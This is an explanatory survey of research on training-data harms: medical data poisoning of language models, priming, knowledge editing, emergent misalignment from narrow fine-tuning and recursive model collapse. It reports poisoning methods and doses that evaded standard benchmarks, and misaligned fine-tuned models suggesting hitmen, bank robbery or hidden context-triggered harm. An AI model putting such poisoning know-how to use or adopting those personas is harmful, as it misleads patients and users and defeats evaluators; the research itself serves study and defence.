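Medical misinformation in training data can damage a model's answers about topics the attacker never mentioned, at least when there is a lot of it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training dataset, with false medical articles. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write the articles in the style of research papers and give advice that contradicts accepted practice. Producing 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

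The first experiments in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* targeted general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, poisoning some terms in each area and leaving others alone as controls. The supplement describes six poisoned models and a clean one, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens of text. Poison made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' text, or roughly 157 or 314 million tokens. Human reviewers then judged whether the models' statements about each term could harm a patient.

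The poisoned models produced more harmful statements than the clean model about both the terms under attack and the control terms. The increase for the control terms surprised the researchers. It has at least two possible explanations, and comparing poisoned and control terms doesn't show which is right. The control terms may be related to the poisoned ones, in which case the damage resembles bleed-through. Or the models may have learned a general habit from thousands of articles written against accepted medicine in the same academic tone, which would be closer to the broad change of character that other researchers have found after narrow fine-tuning.

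The widely reported figure of 0.001% comes from a separate attack on the topic of vaccines. It was the smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers. The model in that test had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the poison was about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles of average length. Futurism's news report *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' figure of a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Most of the model's answers about vaccines were evidently no worse than before. The finding about unattacked terms comes from the models with 500 to 1,000 times that share of poison, so it doesn't show that damage from such a small dose spreads.

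The medical attack used about seven times as many documents as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study and had a much weaker effect, as we would expect if false claims have to compete with true ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies measure success very differently. A better test would train models of several sizes on the same number of false articles, but Alber and colleagues report their doses as shares of the training data.

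Standard benchmarks did not detect the damage. In tests by Alber and colleagues, the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on two benchmarks of general language ability, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, and on several sets of medical questions, including some from licensing and entrance exams. The medical results may not be very informative, because models this small probably do not score far above guessing on a doctor's exam, so they have little room to get worse. The general tests are more informative. LAMBADA, for example, requires a model to predict the last word of a story passage, which would be very difficult for a model that had lost the meanings of common words.

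Three attempted remedies did not significantly reduce the harmful answers. The researchers told the model with 0.001% poisoned training data to follow the best medical evidence, and in another test gave it relevant abstracts from the medical literature. They also took a model with 0.1% poisoned training data and fine-tuned it on more than 16,000 medical questions and answers. However, these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and a modern chatbot might respond better.

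### One surprising sentence

A single new text can affect a language model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this effect priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. In their main example, a model learned a text that ends by naming vermilion as the colour most associated with joy. When asked about the colour of polluted water, the model then said it was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion. It also mentioned vermilion when asked about the colour of sand and human skin.

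The researchers wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of a language model and trained on each one separately. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. In the main experiments, the new text, a single sentence or short passage, replaced one of the eight samples in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row.

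They measured priming by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training, in prompts on the same theme:

S = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

For "vermilion", the prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The color of sand typically is". A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio of probabilities, it can be large even when the keyword stays very unlikely. If a probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but a user would almost never see the word. The vermilion answers show that the effect can reach actual output, but the scores alone don't measure how often it does.

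Priming from a text about a colour affected prompts about countries or jobs much less than it affected other prompts about colours, though some effect remained. Damage from "dog" similarly declined with distance in the image generators. The effect on related prompts was milder than the effect on "puppy", however. The language model in the example still gave the right colour for polluted water, but added a wrong one.

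The most consistent predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its new context, measured by the probability the model gave it before training. Sun and colleagues also tested other measurements, including the length of the text and the model's overall error on it. Training on the text caused priming when the keyword's probability was below about one in a thousand, but very little when it was higher. The same threshold held for three families of models, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

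The way language models learn may explain this. If the model gives the keyword a probability p, the error on that word is −log p, and each training step raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p. This increase is almost the same for a probability of one in a hundred as for one in a million, so the less likely word needs many more steps before the model predicts it reliably, and each step changes weights that other colour prompts also use.

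Sun and colleagues tested a related idea by comparing how well a model had memorised a text with how much priming it showed. The two rose together in PaLM 2, as expected under this explanation, but not in Gemma or Llama. The researchers say they still do not understand the mechanism.

Priming needs very little exposure. In another experiment, the new text appeared once every 20 batches, or in one sample out of 160, and the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three exposures. Text that is both rare and surprising can therefore cause priming, which should worry anyone who trains on unusual claims from the web, whether or not someone planted them.

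The researchers found two remedies that reduce priming but still let the model learn the new text:

- The first is to rewrite the text so that the surprising word comes less abruptly, with intermediate statements that lead up to it. They tried this on the 48 texts that caused the most priming. The median score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Because the rewriting changed the keyword's probability and kept the content, this is good evidence that surprise causes priming and does not merely accompany it.
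- The second is to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the weights and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this lowered the median priming score by 96%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text did not suffer. It is unclear why the biggest changes should be the ones that spread.

Sun and colleagues also taught a model two unrelated texts at the same time, and each caused as much priming as it had alone. Two poisoned concepts likewise coexisted in an image generator, where general damage appeared only in tests with far more poisoned concepts. The researchers describe their test with two texts as a first step, and they did not test hundreds.

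### When one edited fact breaks many others

The most dramatic spread of damage was found in a small artificial model, and it came from knowledge editing rather than poisoning. Knowledge editing uses a formula to change a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to one question, such as who is president. It adds no false documents to the training data, and the update contains no clean text to correct side effects. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) examines how such an edit affects related facts.

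Researchers arranged 2,048 numbered items in three different rings and trained a tiny two-layer language model on statements about which item stands one to four places from another. The model recalled between 94% and 99% of these facts. Its internal vectors for the items also formed a ring, so it had apparently learned the overall arrangement as well as the separate facts.

The researchers then replaced a single fact, such as the neighbour of one item, with a false one. If the false answer was one place away from the true one, the model's accuracy on other facts fell by only about 2 percentage points. At two places, it fell by about 67 points, and at three or four places by about 75. Accuracy fell just as much on facts about the two rings that the researchers had not edited. Even correcting one of the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by 22 points on average.

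To measure the distortion inside the model, they calculated the distance between the vectors of every pair of items before and after the edit:

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the table of distances before the edit and D′ the table afterwards. R was about 1.8 for false answers one place away and rose to between 27 and 29 at four places. In plots of the vectors, the ring gradually broke up, which the researchers call representation shattering. They think this happens because the edit has to move one item to a distant place on the ring, and the rest of the ring moves too because the items share weights.

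The toy model lost most of what it had learned because of one false fact, a more extreme result than any in the image experiments. But it had little to store besides the three rings, and its facts depended on one another far more tightly than most facts in a large model do. The result shows that one small change can cause general damage in a transformer, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is in practice.

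Nishi and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in Llama 3 8B. They edited the model's answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. As the error in the new answers grew from one month to three, the circle that the months form inside the model became more distorted, and accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark gradually declined. The experiment used 36 edits, all about the months, so it does not show that one false fact about a month harms a large model's reasoning.

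Other work on editing found no such general harm. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts and report that the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. The editing method and the kind of fact probably matter a great deal. Months form a closed circle, so changing one position conflicts with all the others, whereas a false claim about one drug contradicts few other things a model has learned.

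### Has a language model lost its concepts?

None of these studies shows that a small amount of poisoned data makes a language model lose concepts in general. The toy model with three rings comes closest, but its damage came from an edit to its weights. The medical models gave worse answers about terms the attack hadn't targeted, but only after training on at least 157 million tokens of false text. They still did as well as the clean model on tests of general language ability.

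This doesn't show that language models are safe from implosion, because none of the experiments resembles the ones that ruined the image generators. Hidden triggers don't change the meanings of everyday words, and the priming experiments used at most two texts at a time. A comparable test would fine-tune a language model on false statements about several hundred common words at once, then check its understanding of other words. It would also need a second model with the same amount of fine-tuning on true statements, since fine-tuning on clean data alone nearly halved Llama's score on simple science questions.

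## How narrow bad examples change behaviour broadly

A few thousand bad examples about one subject can change how a language model answers questions about almost anything else. For example, the model may advise a user who complains about her husband to hire a hitman. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means harmful behaviour. Unlike an imploded image generator, which can no longer draw what the prompt asks for, a language model with emergent misalignment usually stays fluent and keeps most of its abilities.

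### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), first published as a preprint in February 2025, describes the experiment that made the effect known. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model, on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer was code with a security hole, given without comment or warning.

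The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave coherent but harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

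These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions, and that the rate on a wider set of 48 was only 6%.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. One model was trained on secure code, another on examples of complying with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with requests that asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

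The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make quick money. This makes it more plausible that the false medical articles of Alber and colleagues also taught a general habit, which would explain the harmful statements about terms the researchers hadn't attacked.

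### A direction that many bad models share

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This is a second network that splits a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) into many features, each a direction in the space of activations. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most after fine-tuning on bad answers and tested each one by adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o.

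Adding any one of ten features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective feature responded most strongly to texts that quote morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm and satirical bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature was enough by itself to distinguish all the misaligned models in this comparison from the aligned ones.

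Wang and colleagues also summarise *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* by Soligo, Turner and others (2025), which found a shared direction more simply, by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations for good answers from its average for bad ones. Adding this vector to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned.

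Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations were similar across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

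When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may simply have blocked the training. Better evidence comes from the reverse test, in which adding the directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. All these results come from a single model.

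The bad character probably comes from pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely sources, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This doesn't show that a model trained without such stories would be immune.

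### Why one general change is easier to learn

A simplified model shows how examples about code can affect advice about marriage. Suppose that pretraining has taught the model two characters, a careful assistant and a malicious one, and that each answer is a mixture of what the two would write. Let π be the weight of the malicious character, p_bad the probability that it would give a certain training answer, and p the probability that the whole model would. A training step on that answer then changes the log-odds of the malicious character in proportion to

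π · (p_bad/p − 1)

Training on an answer raises π, the weight on the malicious character, if that character's probability of giving the answer, p_bad, is higher than the whole model's, p. A careful assistant rarely adds a security hole that nobody asked for, so each insecure answer raises π. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, the careful assistant would write it too, so p_bad is close to p and π hardly changes. The formula therefore predicts the result of the teaching control.

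Each of the 6,000 examples needs different code, so changes that fit the details of one are of little use for the others. But all the examples raise the same π, so their effects on it add up. For a similar reason, poisoned pictures of cats were more effective when they were alike. Because the model uses π for every prompt, its advice about marriage changes along with its code.

The model could also fit the training data by becoming malicious only when someone asks for code, but it would then have to learn the condition as well as the behaviour. Learning the condition would not reduce the training error, since the training set contains only requests for code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules in search of such a narrow solution. They found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general at a similar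 or lower training error. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites later work by Soligo and others that looks for fine-tuning directions without the broad effect by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities.

Nadaf calls this explanation the inference account, because the model in effect infers what kind of author it is imitating. He contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which the weights used for the bad task also happen to affect other behaviour. The accumulation account would be closer to the conflicting gradients proposed to explain implosion.

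His measurements give the inference account mixed support. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with a teaching request. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both steps shared, and a step on harmless chat pushed at least as hard. When he spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, broad misalignment increased by more than he could explain by combining the separate effects or by the variety of the data. This result fits the inference account better, because examples from different subjects have little in common except the character behind them. The implosion studies include no such test.

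### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in fine-tuning sets of 6,000 examples. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the set, while insecure code had to make up 75% to do the same. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already stronger, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in the test. Because all the sets were the same size, the results don't show whether the share or the number of bad examples matters, a distinction that proved important for hidden triggers.

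These thresholds also depend on the test questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations rather than with secure code. This seemed to remove the problem on the eight standard questions. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%.

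The researchers then repeated the questions but told the models to write each answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

This is probably because the conversations supplied a condition missing from the original training set. With examples of both kinds, a model can reduce its error by being malicious around code and helpful elsewhere. The good data then limits the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

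Everyday topics, not just code, can trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. A developer who tests only ordinary questions would miss this misalignment.

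### How quickly clean data reverses the effect

Emergent misalignment can fade within a few dozen training steps. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, this time using secure code, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

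These numbers make the repair look more complete than it was. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Data from another subject evidently suppresses the broad change in behaviour more than it undoes what the model learned from the original bad examples.

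Dubiński and colleagues tried a much longer repair, which left a little misalignment. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model originally trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of ordinary questions, but 0.41% when the prompt asked for a Python string. The repair mostly worked even for those prompts. Conditional misalignment was far more frequent in models trained on good and bad data together.

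It is uncertain how many clean examples are needed to repair a misaligned model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The study used one model, so it does not refute the results for GPT-4o, but it suggests that some quick repairs depend on superficial features of the data.

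### How much of the effect is real

Emergent misalignment is hard to measure because a language model usually grades the answers. In *Position*, a critique of research on humanlike failures in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers in several ways. The share graded as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the grading and how borderline scores were treated.

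Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Any unusual fine-tuning data may therefore produce misalignment rates of a few per cent. The 20% rate for GPT-4o is well above this level, but many results for smaller models are not.

The control that pairs insecure code with a teaching request is the best support for the explanation by intent, but it is also less reliable than it first appeared. Nadaf's Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when the same code came with a teaching request. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after training on the teaching version, but the rate was 7.1%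 when they worded the questions like the teaching requests. In GPT-4o, the rate for those questions stayed at 0.3%.

Another objection is that fine-tuning may have made the models confused rather than malicious. This seems right for some data. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written answers with natural mistakes, misalignment and incoherence rose together. If they stopped training before the model became noticeably incoherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. But confusion can't explain every case. Turner and others (2025) report training 14-billion-parameter models whose answers were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time.

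The most thorough answer to these doubts is a benchmark by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items from the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

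(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The table gives averages over all behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Score | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
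| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The control models scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the shifts. Lost ability does not explain most of them either, because only two models lost more than two points. The drop in coherent answers is more worrying, because the score leaves out incoherent ones. For six of the models, the score therefore describes a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of answers.

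The original insecure-code data had little effect on these eight models. Their average rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions was 0.00, although discrimination increased on the new tests. The GPT-4o result therefore doesn't hold for every model and training procedure.

The two newest models changed least, but it is too early to call newer models immune. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because of its unusual architecture. They fine-tuned it through small sets of added weights, which reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. They also trained each model only once per dataset.

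### Damaged concepts or a different character

Emergent misalignment is mostly a change in which concepts a model acts on, not damage to the concepts themselves. The best evidence is the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. It gave harmful answers to questions about fishing but harmless answers to ordinary questions, so its weights must still have contained what it needed for good answers. Fine-tuning also did not lower its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Models that are misaligned in every context score lower, but this may not reflect lost knowledge, since a model playing a character that prefers false answers would score lower even if it knew the true ones.

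Training on a hundred or so pieces of secure code quickly repaired GPT-4o. So few examples can't have retaught it what murder or fraud is, which also suggests that it never lost that knowledge. Poisoned image generators, by contrast, lose the link between a word and its meaning.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages what a model has learned about characters, weakening its ability to keep them apart. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while holding constant its questionnaire answers in the role of other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, that would show that its character can change without that ability weakening.

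## How training on model output degrades the next model

In the cases so far, researchers trained models on bad data, such as false captions or code with security holes. A model can also get worse by training on the ordinary output of an earlier model. To study this, researchers fit a model to real data, fit a second model to samples from the first, fit a third to samples from the second, and so on. Each pass is one generation. Unlike poisoning, this process needs no false labels, and its harm builds up gradually over several generations.

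### A bell curve that narrows

In the simplest version of the loop, each sample is a single number, such as a person's height, and the model is a bell curve, also called a Gaussian. The curve has a mean μ, which gives its centre, and a variance σ², which measures its spread. The maximum-likelihood fit chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. For n values x₁ to xₙ, it uses

m = (1/n) · Σ xᵢ and s² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − m)²

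where m and s² are the estimates of μ and σ². Because m is the centre of this particular sample, the values lie slightly closer to m than to the true mean. The estimated variance is therefore slightly too small on average:

expected s² = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

The next generation draws its samples from this narrower curve, and the new fit is again too narrow on average. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% in each generation, so after 100 generations about 37% of it is left.

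Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But the variance in a single run still tends to zero, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs become wide enough to keep the average constant. The maximum-likelihood fit, which divides by n, adds the bias to this effect, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

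The mean of the curve also shifts at random, by about σ/√n in each generation. These shifts get smaller as the curve narrows, so the mean eventually settles, usually at a wrong value.

The number of generations before the curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to n. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow in such simple models when the samples are large. Developers train real generators on millions or billions of samples, so this effect alone would hardly matter. But experiments with image generators found obvious damage within ten generations, so that damage must have other causes.

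### Rare words go first

The loop can also lose things completely. Suppose a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a generation consists of 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a word is missing from the output used to train the next model, and that model only counts words, it gives the word a probability of zero. Its own output can't contain the word, so no later generation can bring it back. A word that has only become less frequent could still recover by chance.

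Suresh and colleagues worked out how quickly this happens. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the chance that it has disappeared after k generations is approximately

e^(−λ · gₖ)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − e^(−g), with g the value before it. The table gives percentages calculated from this formula.

| Occurrences in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
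|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. The counting model loses every word but one after enough generations. A neural language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in theory return, but it would hardly ever appear in the model's samples.

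### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the name "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), after first calling it "model dementia". They published a revised version in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). An *Author Correction* (2025) corrects one symbol and does not change the results.

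The *Nature* version names three sources of error. The main one is statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples and causes the losses in both examples above. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data, such as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. On its own, it does harm only in the first generation, because a single bell curve can perfectly fit samples from another. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data. These errors can add up over generations, but they sometimes offset one another.

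Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

The small models reached the late stage. A model trained on two clusters of points had clearly lost their shape by generation 50, and by generation 2,000 its output had shrunk almost to a single point. Another model's pictures of handwritten digits looked like a mixture of all the digits by generation 20.

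The language-model experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with only 125 million parameters. The researchers measured its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where a lower value means better predictions. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write another 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on this text and repeated the process up to generation 9, with five separate runs.

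Training on generated text raised the models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points, which would put it at about 54 to 62. That is much worse than the 34 reached by fine-tuning on real text but far better than the 115 before fine-tuning, so the models had learned part of the task. When the researchers kept 10% of the real text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

Later generations produced more text that the first model rated as very likely, as one would expect if rare content disappears, but also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Such repetition was common, but when the researchers penalised it, perplexity doubled.

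This experiment is weaker evidence than the title of the *Nature* paper suggests. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in the preprint that fine-tuned language models show only early signs of collapse. Their use of beam search to generate text may also have caused some of the loss. Beam search keeps only the most likely continuations at each step (five in this case), so rare text would have become rarer even with an unlimited sample. But every block of generated text started from a real prompt, which may have slowed the decline.

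### Faces and digits

Image generators provide stronger evidence, because researchers trained each generation from scratch. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) used StyleGAN2, a generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. They trained the first generation on 70,000 photographs of faces and each later generation on 70,000 faces produced by the one before it. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, an allusion to mad cow disease.

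A cross-hatched pattern appeared on the faces and became stronger with each generation shown, up to the ninth. The researchers think it may come from the network's design. They also measured quality by precision, the share of generated pictures that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real pictures that closely resemble generated ones. Both declined over the first five generations, while the FID got worse.

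The result changed when the researchers favoured typical faces. Many generators have a setting that produces better-looking pictures by avoiding unusual ones, and people who post only their best pictures have a similar effect. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias with a number, λ, where 1 means no bias and smaller values mean more typical pictures. At λ = 0.7, precision rose instead of falling, but recall fell faster, and by generation 5 the faces were visibly more alike.

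A diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits behaved similarly. Without sampling bias, the ten digits drifted away from real handwriting and merged, and by generation 10 they were illegible. With sampling bias (λ = 0.8), they stayed legible, but the model eventually produced little more than one version of each digit.

For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance of the samples in each generation, so at λ = 0.7 only about 17% of the variance is left after five generations. With 70,000 samples and no sampling bias, five generations of the maximum-likelihood fit would remove less than 0.01% of the expected variance. A face generator is much more complicated than a bell curve, but favoring typical pictures probably reduces variety far more than the limited sample size does.

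### Why bias speeds up the decline

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes repeated training on model output as a random walk. Each generation moves the model's estimate a step away from the previous one. Larger samples make the steps smaller, and the estimation method determines whether they favour a direction.

Suppose the model is a bell curve whose variance stays fixed at 1, so that each generation estimates only the mean. If the estimates are unbiased, steps to the left and right partly cancel, and after T generations the expected squared error is

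T/n

With n = 100 and T = 100, the typical error is about one standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Now suppose that every estimate is too high by 1/√n, which is as large as a typical random step. These errors all point the same way, so after T generations they add up to

T/√n

For the same n and T, this is ten standard deviations. Biased steps therefore move the model away from its starting point much faster, even when each step is small.

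Larger samples can limit the damage, but they have to grow much faster when estimates are biased. Xu and colleagues show that with unbiased estimates of the mean, the sample size has to grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the generation number t. With the biased estimates, it has to grow faster than t². By generation 100, the unbiased estimates require somewhat more than 100 times the original sample, and the biased ones more than 10,000 times. Doubling the sample in every generation would keep the unbiased mean's expected squared error below 2/n, but by generation 20 the sample would be about a million times its original size.

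The maximum-likelihood fit of the variance is a common example of a biased estimate, as it is too low on average in every generation. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) found that biased estimates worsen the loss of variety and proposed a way to remove the bias from deep generative models. Beam search and a preference for typical faces have a similar effect because they push every generation in the same direction.

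The proofs cover only models with well-behaved estimates, and it is hard to tell how biased the training of a large network is. Still, the theory explains why repeatedly training models on earlier models' output can do harm within a few generations, even though sampling error alone would take thousands.

### When variety grows

Models trained on model output do not always lose variety. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) fine-tuned two kinds of model for ten generations, using 1,000 captioned pictures each time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (listed as 1.4 in the paper's tables) trained on pictures it had generated from a fixed set of human captions. BLIP-2, which describes pictures, trained on captions it had written for a fixed set of real photographs.

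The pictures became more alike. Their variance, measured with CLIP vectors, fell four times as fast as in a model fine-tuned on real pictures. But the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, went up because objects and background details that the captions didn't mention gradually disappeared. A developer who checked only this score would have seen an improvement. The score usually falls, however, in image generators with hundreds of poisoned concepts.

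The colours also became more saturated, beginning in the first generation, a small error that kept recurring in the same direction. Pictures of people in various occupations increasingly showed women. The captions contained no words about gender, so the researchers suspected that the colour change had caused this shift. When they reduced the saturation after each generation, the shift reversed for most occupations.

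The captions became more varied. By generation 10, BLIP-2 used about 200 more tokens than a model fine-tuned on human captions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the varied photographs, which stayed the same throughout, also made the text more varied. But some of the new variety was noise, since the captions became less grammatical. The captions matched the photographs increasingly well until about generation 3, then less well. OPT-125m had also produced some very unlikely text in later generations, so the two results are less contradictory than they first appear.

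To separate the effect of the loop from that of ordinary training on synthetic data, the researchers fine-tuned other copies only on output from the original model, so errors could not pass from one generation's data to the next. For Stable Diffusion, the difference in FID at generation 10 was fairly small, at 242 in this control and 253 in the loop. The loop mattered more for captions. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, was 0.039 in the control and 0.017 in the loop. Much of the harm to the pictures, as measured by FID, may therefore have come from repeated fine-tuning on a small synthetic dataset, although variance and saturation changed more in the loop.

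When each model also trained on the other's output, the FID reached 312.5 and BLEU-4 fell to 0.009. A second model does not necessarily correct the first one's errors if both keep changing.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers use "model collapse" for several different outcomes, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

| Meaning | Main support | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of rare content | Proofs for counting models; signs of it in OPT-125m | Common words last for many generations |
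| Loss of variety | Proofs for bell curves; faces and digits; pictures from Stable Diffusion | BLIP-2's captions became more varied |
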